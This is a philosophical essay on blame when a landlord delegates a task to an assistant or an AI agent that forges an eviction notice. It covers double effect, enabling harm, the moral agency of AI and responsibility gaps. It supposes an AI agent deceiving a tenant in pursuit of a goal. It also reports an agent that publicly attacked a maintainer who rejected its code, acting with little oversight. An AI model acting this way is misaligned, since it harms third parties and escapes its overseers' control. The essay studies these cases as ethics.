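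In her example of two shopping lists, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list and his basket do not match, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's list and the basket do not match, the detective has made a mistake in his writing. An instruction is like the shopper's list. An assistant who was told to send the forged notice and offered the tenant money instead would have made a mistake, though a welcome one. An assistant who was told to get the flat empty by June and forges a notice to do it has made no mistake by the words of his instruction, though most employers would say that it had unstated limits.

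Someone who did not know about a harm has a better defence than someone who knew and did not care. Anscombe imagines that the pumper knows about the poison but says that he did not care and was only doing his job. That reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it is not one of the answers by which she defines intentional action. She then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so, and she rejects the idea that the real intention is an inner act that sets the body moving. Whatever the pumper intends, he knows that the water will kill people and he keeps pumping. An assistant who recognised the forgery and posted it because posting is his job would be in the same position.

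### Intended harm and foreseen harm

The doctrine of double effect depends on a distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot 1967) explains that a person directly intends the results he aims at and the means he uses to reach them. Other results that he expects, he intends only "obliquely", a term Foot takes from Jeremy Bentham. The doctrine sometimes permits a person to bring about obliquely what he may not directly intend. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bombing but may permit the tactical bombing.

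One way to tell an aim from a side effect is to ask what the person would do if the harm failed to happen. Foot describes the driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five people and towards one. If the one person survives, the driver does not then try to kill him. A judge who frames an innocent man to calm a mob needs him dead, and will find another way to kill him if hanging fails. The landlord who ordered the forged notice is like the judge as far as the deception goes, because his plan fails if the tenant sees through it. The landlord who set the goal is more like the driver, because he would have got everything he wanted if the tenant had accepted £2,000 and left cheerfully.

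He cannot say the same about the loss of her home. He might protest that he wanted only an empty flat. Foot makes fun of this reasoning with an example of potholers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blast him out with dynamite and claim that his death was only a side effect of blowing him to pieces. She argues that an event is still one event even if someone wants it under one description and regrets it under another. The flat cannot be empty while the tenant lives in it, so anyone who aims at an empty flat aims at her leaving, whether he sets the goal or specifies the deed.

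If the tenant ends up sleeping in her car, that is a separate event, and the landlord can truthfully say it was not part of his plan. Her fear on opening the envelope is harder to classify. He only needed her to leave, but a notice like this works by frightening people. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. Delaney is more hopeful in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, and uses the ordinary concept of intention to try to make the doctrine reasonably consistent. Warren Quinn avoided the problem by asking whether the harm comes from deliberately involving the victim in something that serves one's purpose. That seems the better test here, because the landlord who orders the notice uses the tenant's respect for the courts to move her out, even if she is never afraid.

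A harm is not excused just because nobody aimed at it. Suppose the landlord knows that the assistant forged notices to two earlier tenants. He tells it "Get the flat empty by June" and expects it to forge a third. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with gravediggers who passed on the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers wanted anyone to die, but she counts them all as murderers, because earning a living cannot justify killing people even as a side effect. A higher rent does not justify forgery either. Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require people to look for less harmful alternatives, and Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some sacrifice themselves to reduce the harm. The landlord could have added the word "lawfully", though it might have cost him a year's extra rent.

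We should still be careful about saying that the landlord "really" intended the forgery. Joshua Knobe's research suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, and few readers will sympathize with him.

### Allowing harm and making it possible

A landlord who tells his assistant "You may write in my name" isn't aiming at harm, so any complaint about the permission must concern what he let happen. Foot separates two kinds of allowing. A person can refrain from preventing something already under way, as when he leaves a tap leaking when he could stop it. Or he can remove an obstacle that is holding something back, as when he pulls out a plug and the water flows. Foot calls the second kind enabling, and she sets aside giving permission because it involves authority. The landlord's permission involves authority because it changes what the assistant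 is entitled to sign. It also removes an obstacle by making a forgery easier to believe, since the tenant might have been suspicious of a court notice that came with a stranger's letter.

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland argue that enabling harm is distinct from both doing and allowing it. In one of their cases, a cart is rolling downhill towards a rock that would stop it. John removes the rock, and the cart injures Tom. Philosophers agree that John would have done harm if he had pushed the cart, and only allowed it if he had failed to put a rock in its path, but they disagree about removing the rock. When Barry and his co-authors studied how people assign responsibility for compensation, participants treated enabling more like doing harm if the enabler was culpable and more like allowing it if he was innocent.

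That pattern fits the landlord's case quite well. If he had heard the assistant boast about forging notices, letting the assistant use his name would be nearly as bad as sending a forged notice himself. If the assistant had written honest letters for ten years, the landlord would be more like someone who had moved a rock without seeing the cart. Unlike a cart, though, the assistant had to choose to commit forgery. So a permission may contribute less when a person carries out the deed than the results about carts suggest.

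The landlord might also find the notice in the out-tray, realise what it is, and leave it there because he wants the flat back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) discusses a similar pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does not rescue him. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objected that a difference that does not matter in one pair of cases may matter in another. Even if Kagan is right, we can condemn the landlord for leaving the notice there, just as we condemn Jones.

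If the landlord had ordered the notice himself that morning, he would be in a worse moral position than Jones. *Letting Climate Change* discusses a poisoner who has put a lethal dose in a teapot and can still warn the victim, who will drink from it in the afternoon. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have asked philosophers to explain the moral status of such cases of "letting oneself do harm". However we classify the poisoner's silence, it would be strange to treat him as a bystander. A landlord who has told an assistant to get the flat empty by June has a similar chance to call it off if he hears in April how the assistant will do it.

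### The four instructions compared

The table assumes that the landlord meant what he said and had no private plan beyond it, and that the assistant had never forged anything before. "Foresaw" covers what the landlord expected, and "risked" covers harms he made more likely, whether or not he thought of them.

| The landlord said | Intended | Foresaw | Allowed | Risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send her this forged notice" | That the tenant would believe a false court order and leave because of it | Her fear (unless that counts as part of the means) and the cost of moving | This forgery and no other trick | That she would have nowhere to go |
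| "Get the flat empty by June" | That she would leave by June | Some pressure on her, but no particular method | Ordinary means, such as letters, visits and offers of money | Forgery or threats if she refused to go |
| "You may write in my name" | That letters would go out without his signing each one | Routine correspondence | Ordinary business letters | Misuse of his name, which made a forgery easier to believe |
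| "Get it empty, whatever it takes" | That she would leave | That the assistant would go beyond ordinary means if she resisted | Any means at all, so far as it was his to allow | Forgery, threats, changed locks or worse |

These entries change with the circumstances. If the landlord says "You may write in my name" just after the assistant has described the forgery to him, he has agreed to the forgery. If he says "Get the flat empty by June" while handing over the forged notice, he has specified the deed without saying so. His words are evidence of what he had in mind, but someone who relies on them alone can badly misjudge it.

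"Whatever it takes" is the hardest of the four to judge. Anscombe's pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour President Truman, which God and the Good Life reprints in part, accepts that a careful attack on military targets is not murder, even when it is certain to kill some innocent people, but adds that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". That remark applies to a landlord who says "whatever it takes" and means it, because he has declined to consider the possibilities. Many people who use the phrase mean only "try hard", and an assistant who has worked for such a man for years will know that, but a new one may not.

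### From command to silence

Thomas Aquinas made a longer list, with nine ways to share in someone else's wrong. In *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 62, article 7), he asks who besides the thief must make good a theft. A person can command the theft, advise it, consent to it, encourage it by flattery, shelter the thief or take part. He can also keep silent, fail to prevent the theft or fail to report it.

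Aquinas assigns different duties of restitution to people who contribute to a theft. Those who command it must always repay the victim, as must those who consent when it could not happen without their consent, shelter the thieves, share in the theft and its proceeds, or fail to prevent it when that is their duty, as it is for rulers. Advisers and flatterers owe restitution only if the theft probably resulted from what they said. The duty falls first on the commander and then on the person who carried out the theft, and once one of them has repaid the victim, the others need not pay him again. Someone who commands a theft that never happens owes nothing, because nobody has lost anything, even though his intention was just as bad. Aquinas is therefore determining who must make up the loss, not how guilty each person is.

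Eviction by forgery is not quite theft, but Aquinas's list fits much of the landlord's case. "Send her this forged notice" is a command. The landlord who leaves the notice in the out-tray is silent and fails to stop it, and as the assistant's employer he was surely bound to speak. "You may write in my name" is consent, though only to letters. "Get the flat empty by June" has no obvious place on the list, because Aquinas's commander orders the taking itself, whereas a landlord can empty a flat honestly if the tenant agrees to go. We could stretch "counsel" to cover the instruction, and then the landlord would owe restitution because the forgery probably resulted from what he said. That is a sensible rule about who should pay, but it would be too harsh as a rule about blame, since it ignores whether he had any idea what the assistant might do.

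Anscombe also thought that people can share in the guilt of a bad action by praising, flattering or defending it, which was partly why she objected to Truman's honorary degree. Her claim is broader than Aquinas's, because his flatterer praises a thief's courage and so moves him to steal, while the Oxford dons were honouring a man for something already done. If the landlord congratulates the assistant after the tenant has gone, Anscombe's view would make him a party to the forgery even if he had known nothing about it beforehand. It seems truer to say that he has committed a second, smaller wrong of his own and made the next forgery more likely.

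### A wish that sounds like an order

Aquinas speaks of "express command", but powerful people do not always need to give one. In December 1170 four knights killed Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, in his cathedral. History Revealed's *Will no one rid me of this meddlesome priest?* retells the familiar story that they had taken an angry outburst by Henry II as an order to kill Becket.

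Nobody knows what the king said. Edward Grim, who saw the murder, wrote soon afterwards that Henry had complained of the "miserable drones and traitors" in his household who let a low-born cleric treat their lord with contempt. According to English History, Grim could not have heard the outburst himself, so his account is hearsay. The question "who shall deliver me from this turbulent Priest?" comes from a book that Robert Dodsley published in 1740, and "meddlesome priest" comes from the 1964 film *Becket*.

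The wording affects whether the king gave an instruction at all and, if he did, what kind. Neither version specifies a killing, though Dodsley's comes close to setting a goal. In Grim's version the king only reproaches his household, and the knights would have had to work out for themselves both what he wanted and how to achieve it.

The Church treated the king differently from the killers. According to the historian Anne Duggan, it issued censures against the murderers and their helpers in March 1171, while the pope only told Henry to stay out of churches until papal legates arrived. Duggan writes that Henry cleared himself of direct complicity at Avranches in May 1172 and made a series of binding commitments. The chronicler Roger de Hoveden records Henry's oath that he had "neither commanded nor wished" the killing. Henry still did penance, on the ground that his anger had probably prompted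 it.

The distinction behind the settlement is sound, though an oath from a king who was bargaining with the pope is weak evidence of what he wished. Even if Henry wanted nobody dead, he had raged about an enemy in front of armed men who depended on his favour, and he should have known how they might take it. A landlord who tells a friend in the pub that he wishes the flat were empty has given no instruction. If he says it every morning to an assistant who hopes for promotion, he has at least some reason to expect the assistant to act.

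### Is it less bad to set a goal?

There is a good case that a person who sets a goal is less to blame for the deed than one who specifies it. If a landlord says "Get the flat empty by June" and his assistant forges a notice, the landlord did not intend the forgery, and he might have forbidden it if the assistant had asked. The assistant thought of it and chose it, whereas an assistant ordered to send the forged notice adopts the landlord's plan. Decent people also normally delegate by setting goals. Clients could not employ a solicitor or a plumber if they had to either approve each step in advance or take the blame for whatever the professional decided to do.

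On the other hand, specifying a deed limits the harm as well as causing it. An assistant told to send a forged notice will send one, and if the tenant ignores it, the assistant will probably come back for further instructions. An assistant told to empty the flat by June may go on to cut off the heating and then change the locks, because each failure gives him a reason to try something worse. The tenant might well prefer that the landlord had ordered only the forgery.

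Some principals also keep their instructions vague on purpose. A landlord who tells his assistant, "Get it empty by June, and don't tell me how," is making sure he won't know what it does. John also caused his own ignorance when he threw away the treadmill's booklet, but the landlord does so deliberately. The landlord is as ready to profit from a forgery as a man who orders one, and he has prepared to let the assistant take the blame.

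The most useful question is what the landlord would have said if the assistant had told him in May that forgery was the only way left. If he would have refused, he is less to blame than a landlord who orders the forgery, and may be guilty only of negligence or of nothing. If he would have agreed or pretended not to hear, it is hard to see why he should be blamed much less for not having explicitly asked for forgery. The answer matters because it shows what he was already prepared to accept when he gave the instruction, and he can deserve blame for that, though people do not deserve blame merely for what they would have done in other circumstances. Setting a goal is usually less culpable than specifying a wrongful deed because most people who set goals would be dismayed to learn of a forgery, but there is a large exception for those who would not.

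### When the executor has no conscience

Suppose the landlord replaces the assistant with an AI agent that drafts, prints and posts letters, and writes "You may write in my name" into its standing instructions. Whether software could have anything like a conscience is disputed, but suppose this agent has none.

One argument holds that a landlord's loose permission makes him more responsible when he gives it to a machine. Most human assistants would not forge a court order even if nobody had forbidden it, because they would think it wrong or fear prison. A landlord who lets one of them act in his name can therefore reasonably leave the limits unstated. If a machine has neither scruples nor fear, the limits he sets may be the only safeguard.

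Quinn went further in a case about an ordinary train, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You are on the train, travelling to rescue some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on because you want to reach your destination. Quinn held that you kill the person, even though you did nothing, because the train acts as your agent. He thought you would not have killed anyone if you had let it run on for some other reason and would not have minded somebody else stopping it. By the same reasoning, a landlord who sees his software preparing a forged notice and leaves it running because he wants the flat is doing harm, not just allowing it. Quinn's case does not cover a landlord who has no idea what the software is preparing.

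But an executor without a conscience may also have no grudges or greed. A human assistant who dislikes the tenant, or hopes for a bonus, might misuse the landlord's name without encouragement. Software permitted to write letters but given no task will normally write none. The danger comes when somebody adds a goal. "You may write in my name" and "Get the flat empty by June" may each be harmless alone, but together they give a program both a reason to pressure the tenant and the means to do it. The landlord might write the permission in January and set the goal in April without considering them together.

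People can also lack a conscience, and the Jewish authorities who held a sender accountable for choosing a willing sinner were talking about people. The permission is more serious because the landlord knows, or should know, that the executor is unlikely to hold back. Most AI agents decline some requests, but if they question as few as Tomašev and colleagues believe, the landlord cannot count on a refusal.

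He can let the software draft letters but prevent it from sending them until he has read them, which is harder to do with a person. If he removes that check to save half an hour a day and the software sends a forged notice, he cannot fairly say that he trusted the software not to do so.

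## Can the machine itself be to blame?

Suppose a landlord tells his software only to get a flat empty by June, and it sends the tenant a forged notice. Forgery would have appalled him. If a human assistant had done this, the tenant could blame the assistant, whether or not she also blamed the landlord. She can blame the software only if it is a moral agent. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions.

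A machine can much more easily be an agent in a weaker sense. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent of a very limited kind, but nobody would think it deserved blame for sucking up an earring. Depending on the theory, blame requires an agent that can respond to moral reasons, has a will that can be good or ill, or can answer for its actions and change because of blame.

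### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An executor has to notice what matters morally, treat it as counting for or against an action, and adjust what it does. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He might notice that the short way would injure someone without treating that as a reason to take the longer one. Semler adds that a moral agent must understand why its reasons matter, which includes being able to explain them and apply them to a new case.

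AI models can do much of this in conversation. If someone asks whether a landlord may send a tenant a forged court order, most will explain that this is fraud and why it is wrong. It is harder to tell whether the explanation is connected to how the model behaves. Joshua May, a philosopher interviewed by UAB Reporter (2026), distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them right). According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the "facsimile problem".

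May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *Nature* that existing tests cannot establish moral competence. Models have already seen the standard questions and the commentary on them. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open replies. A competent judge of a lie would care that it kept a surprise party secret, but not that it was told on a Monday. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that many tests point out the morally relevant features in advance. An AI agent dealing with a tenant has to find those features itself, and they may be buried in a long email about the boiler.

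May concludes that current systems lack moral competence, though future ones might have it. Other researchers are more optimistic and think the low scores are partly due to how the tests set the task. People's answers also vary with the wording of a question, and Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control does not require anyone to respond to every good reason. AI agents probably respond to moral reasons unevenly, to a degree nobody has yet established.

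*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models do not respond to reasons at all. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one, often partly at random. The same request might therefore produce a forged notice on one run and a polite letter on the next. Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but the model calculates the probabilities from everything in the request. If evidence that a letter would deceive someone reliably made the model less likely to produce it, that would look much like sensitivity to a reason. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, which leaves out the later stages in which developers reward or penalise a model's own outputs.

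### A will that can be good or ill

P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that blame responds to the attitude behind an action. If someone steps on our hand, it hurts as much whether or not they meant to, but we resent it if they did. The landlord's software probably bears the tenant no malice, but indifference would be enough to blame a person. We don't blame a storm for its indifference, because it could never have cared about the people it harms. So we need to know whether the software could care about the tenant, or have any attitude of its own.

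Keshet thinks a machine cannot be to blame, and compares a language model to a thermometer. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives the wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet believes that a model's outputs also get their meaning from the people who read them, so the model cannot commit itself to anything. It may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and later a justification for breaking one, without being committed to either.

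Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions need not involve feelings, so a machine with no consciousness could in principle want other people to be well off. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to have that belief. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we cannot imagine its suffering. This reply works against anyone who thinks we must share the victim's experience, but it is less effective against Véliz, because everyone who understands the octopus's case has felt pain.

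Semler admits that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, and the argument is about machines people might build. Even if it succeeds, it gives the tenant no reason to think the software she is dealing with has the right kind of will.

### Answering and changing

If the tenant wrote back to ask why she had received a false court order, the software could reply within seconds with reasons and an apology. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that this would be only a performance, because an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. He slightly overstates the point about repair, since software with access to the landlord's bank account could send her compensation. But the money would be the landlord's, so the software would give up nothing.

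Criticism can change what an AI agent does. A complaint may affect its later replies, the deployer can rewrite its standing instructions, and the developer can retrain the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders thought in 2004 that this was enough for a kind of accountability without responsibility. They compared artificial agents with dogs, which we correct without holding them morally responsible, and noted that people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Correcting a program in this way seems closer to repairing a machine than to blaming it. A person who takes blame seriously changes because he sees that the complaint is justified, but a developer could retrain software even when it had done nothing wrong, for example because it was too honest.

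*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the search for the right capacities and treats answerability as a standing that people give one another. Joanna Bryson similarly thinks a society could choose to treat machines as responsible, but sees no good reason to. A society can decide who has to reply to complaints, but it cannot make something deserve blame by deciding that it does, just as medieval courts did not make pigs guilty by putting them on trial.

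### Tool, mindless agent or moral agent

People who agree that the software does not deserve blame can still disagree about what it is. Deborah Johnson holds that computer systems have no purposes except those their designers and users give them, which makes them something like tools. She is largely right about where the purposes come from, but someone using a tool usually decides more of the details. A landlord with a hammer chooses which nail to hit, but if he tells software to empty a flat, its output determines whether the tenant gets an offer of money or a forged notice. Chai and Railton point out that much of the value of such systems comes from leaving details to them, since driverless taxis would be useless if passengers had to specify every turn of the wheel.

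Floridi accepts that these systems act but denies that they have minds. He and Sanders hold that a program can be a source of moral action if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) extends his account to ChatGPT and other generative models. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of one of his lectures, describes AI that can solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". On this view, the tenant can truthfully say that the software deceived her, but she has no grounds for resenting it. The view may underrate the models' ability to use reasons, but it describes her situation better than calling the software a tool.

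Others would call some machines limited moral agents. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that we cannot see clearly enough inside language models to apply the traditional tests, and proposes ten functional criteria instead, including sensitivity to context. These could help a landlord choose which system to trust with his letters, but a system might meet all ten and still have no will that could be blamed. A stricter view applies the term "synthetic moral agent" only to machines that can reflect on the aims people gave them and revise those aims. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* concludes that current systems lack the necessary self-reflection, but does not rule out limited moral agency in future ones.

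Daniel Dennett thought that a computer could be fully responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, like HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that any engineered machine could be, because its makers determined its capacities. That objection may also rule out human responsibility, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. There is no obvious proof that a blameworthy machine is impossible, but that does not give the tenant grounds to blame the one that wrote to her.

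### What a refusal shows

Suppose instead that the landlord types "Send her this forged notice" and the software declines. It replies that sending a false court order would be fraud, and offers to draft a lawful letter. A human assistant who did the same would deserve some credit for recognizing that the request was wrong and acting on it.

The software might have refused because a separate filter blocks any request containing the word "forged", because the developer trained the model to decline anything that resembles fraud, or because the model is sensitive to the fact that the tenant would be deceived. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* distinguishes a system that follows a norm because it is committed to it, which deserves praise, from one that merely conforms, but a single refusal could come from either kind of system.

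The landlord could learn more about why the software refused by varying the request. If he calls the document "a reminder in court format" and the software sends it, the earlier refusal depended on his wording. If he truthfully explains that he needs a fake notice for a class on spotting fraud and the software still refuses, it isn't responding to the deception that made the original request wrong. If it refused whenever somebody would be deceived and helped when nobody would be, however he worded the request, that would be good evidence that it responds to a moral reason. It would not show that the software cares about the tenant or can answer to her. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes moral competence, which concerns judgment, from moral agency, which includes bearing responsibility.

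For delegation, a test that never mentions forgery is more revealing. A landlord asks the software for an empty flat, the tenant turns down two offers of money, and a forged notice is one possible next step. Software that refuses to forge a document on request may still forge one in this case.

Anyone who gives the software moral credit for refusing must also be prepared to blame it when it does something wrong, such as sending a forgery, rather than call it a mere tool. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* classes an agent that violates its own commitment as blameworthy on the face of it.

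### Is the machine like an innocent executor?

If the software cannot be blamed, it resembles what criminal lawyers call an innocent agent, whose act the law treats as the act of the person directing it. The comparison works well when the landlord orders the forged notice, because he intends the deception and nobody else's free and informed choice comes between his order and its effect on the tenant. If the software has no intentions, then on Garcia-Godinez's account it cannot be a proxy, and the landlord has deceived the tenant himself, using the software to do it.

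This comparison holds even if AI agents are unpredictable. Catherine Michael did not predict that a five-year-old would give her baby the laudanum, but she was still guilty of the murder she had intended. In the same way, a landlord who wants the tenant deceived is just as responsible if the software deceives her with a different document.

When the principal only sets a goal, the comparison breaks down because he did not intend the deception, and the executor's innocence does not change that. Suppose a father sends his five-year-old to ask the neighbours to turn their music down, and the boy throws a stone through their window. The boy is hardly to blame, but it does not follow that his father broke the window. We would want to know whether the boy had thrown stones before, because how predictable he is affects what his father should have expected. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for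 Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses software that attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses, likewise leaves responsibility for foreseeable actions with the user who delegates them.

The software also differs from Michael's nurse, who would probably have refused to help if she had known the truth about the bottle. The software may have had the relevant facts, including that no court had issued the order, and sent the notice anyway. If it is innocent, it is because it lacks some capacity, as the five-year-old boy did. Few people would let a child that young write letters in their name, but it is easy to forget that software may lack such a capacity when it writes like a solicitor.

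### Naming the machine as the culprit

Schiavi worries about what he calls "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying that the AI agent did it. He describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib. After Shambaugh rejected code submitted by an AI agent, the agent published a blog post portraying his decision as prejudiced. The person responsible for the agent later told him anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. That may be true, but the person could have supervised it more closely. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) suggest that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame away from the companies and their developers.

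However, calling something an agent does not necessarily excuse the person who directs it. A gunman is fully an agent, and the boss who sent him is still to blame for the killing. Blame is not a fixed amount to be divided, so a user would be just as blameworthy even if the machine fully deserved blame too. Blaming the machine is therefore a bad excuse whatever the machine turns out to be, but people may still accept it. An AI agent is also convenient to blame, because it has no reputation to protect and often apologises as soon as someone accuses it.

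Floridi and Sanders thought that treating artificial agents as accountable would make people feel less need to find a human culprit at any cost. They had a point, because we should not blame a user who took every sensible precaution merely because we cannot blame the software. Schiavi's proposal can allow for this. He wants every AI agent to have a publicly named person who authorises a limited range of actions and remains answerable even if the agent goes beyond it. That person would owe Shambaugh or the tenant an explanation, which might show that the person was not to blame.

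## Can there be harm for which nobody is to blame?

Suppose the law required every AI agent to have a named person, as Schiavi proposes, and the person named for the landlord's software gave an explanation that nobody could fault. The tenant would still have lost her home to a forged notice. If the software cannot deserve blame either, it seems nobody does. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such harms occur and whether it matters if they do.

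### Learning machines and killer robots

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says that a manufacturer passes control of an ordinary machine to its operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that machines which learn while they work do not fit this rule. One of his examples is a set of office lifts that adapt to traffic by trial and error, so they have to make some mistakes in order to improve. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias adds that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly does not help,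 since a statistic does not rule out a mistake on a particular afternoon.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers a worse case, in which an uncrewed aircraft directed by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they could neither control nor predict everything it would do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer does when a shell may land off target. But the aircraft, unlike a shell, picks its own target, and Sparrow thinks the orders given to such a weapon influence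 its actions without determining them. He also thinks we cannot hold the machine responsible, because only something that can suffer can be punished.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own choices that the officers who send them into battle do not control them, but the children understand too little to be responsible for the people they kill.

Matthias and Sparrow differ in their details, but we can combine their arguments as follows:

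1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. Some machines cause harms that no human being controlled or could foresee well enough to meet that test.
3. The machines themselves cannot be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for those harms.
5. Some of those harms call for somebody to blame.
6. So there are responsibility gaps.

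Sparrow's conclusion that armies should not use these weapons also depends on the premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can typically be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if we kill them with such weapons, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so critics have to deny 1, 2, 3 or 5. Premise 3 is fairly safe for present machines. Premise 2 is less secure, and one of Sparrow's reasons for it is mistaken. He claims that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, but the gang boss is responsible for what his gunman does. Sparrow can drop this claim, though, and rely on the commander's lack of control.

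### Is it enough to control the risk?

Johannes Himmelreich denies premise 2. He argues that a commander who cannot control whom the weapon kills can still control the risk that it will kill the wrong people, because he can choose not to use it (summarised in Oimann and Tollon, 2025, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*). On this view, anyone who knowingly uses an unpredictable machine has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

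A similar reply applies to knowledge. The owner of the office tower could not predict that the lifts would strand this executive on this afternoon, but anyone who has read Matthias's article knows that learning lifts sometimes make mistakes. Ignorance about a kind of machine also becomes a worse excuse as that kind of machine becomes familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet when worms were new. It spread much faster than he expected. His surprise may have been some excuse then, but nobody would accept it today.

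However, controlling a risk is not the same as controlling the harm. A careful bus company knows that one of its buses will probably kill somebody over the next fifty years. It could remove that risk by closing, but we do not think it should. If a well-maintained bus with a sober, attentive driver hits a child who runs into the road, the company controlled the risk but is not to blame. Himmelreich's argument therefore shows that we can blame a commander for taking a risk that was not worth taking, or for taking a risk carelessly. But in some cases the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care, and in those cases step 4 seems to be true.

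Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, offers another reason to doubt premise 2. He accepts that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated kinds of agency, but denies that we should think of them as independent agents. If a driverless car is more like a junior partner working under its owner, the owner does not lose responsibility when the car chooses a lane. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a responsibility gap from the word "autonomous", but it is less helpful if the owner is asleep and doesn't know what the car is doing.

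Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp say that these cases lack control, not responsibility. Their view has a practical advantage, because it directs attention to making the machine safer before anyone gets hurt. But Matthias also thinks that control is missing. That is his premise 2, and if premise 1 is true, it follows that nobody is to blame. So their proposal gives us something better to worry about, but it doesn't show that his argument fails. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing concept of a gap is defective and replaces it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Problems of knowledge are certainly worth separating from problems of control. A widow who cannot find out which of several engineers made a fatal mistake has a different complaint from one whose husband died in a car that nobody was in a position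 to stop.

### Changing what we mean by responsibility

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Oimann and Tollon, he follows P. F. Strawson in treating responsibility as something people do with one another. We resent, forgive, demand explanations and make allowances, and we adjust these responses to the different individuals we deal with. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to deal with machines. He disputes premise 1, which sets a single test that a person must pass before anyone may hold her responsible.

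Some philosophers think that a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as how much control she had, and that we should hold her responsible only if those facts hold. Others think that our practices of holding people responsible settle who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon use this disagreement to explain why the debate about the responsibility gap has made little progress. All the philosophers they examined who believe in the gap were in the first group.

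The usual objection to the second group is that a practice can be mistaken, as the medieval pig trials were. Strawson's followers can reply that blame must also be fitting, but it is hard to see how they could say when it is fitting without mentioning control. Tigard is probably right that we can respond to a harm in more ways than by blaming somebody, but that does not help to show that a careful engineer is blameworthy.

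### Gaps that nobody needs to fill

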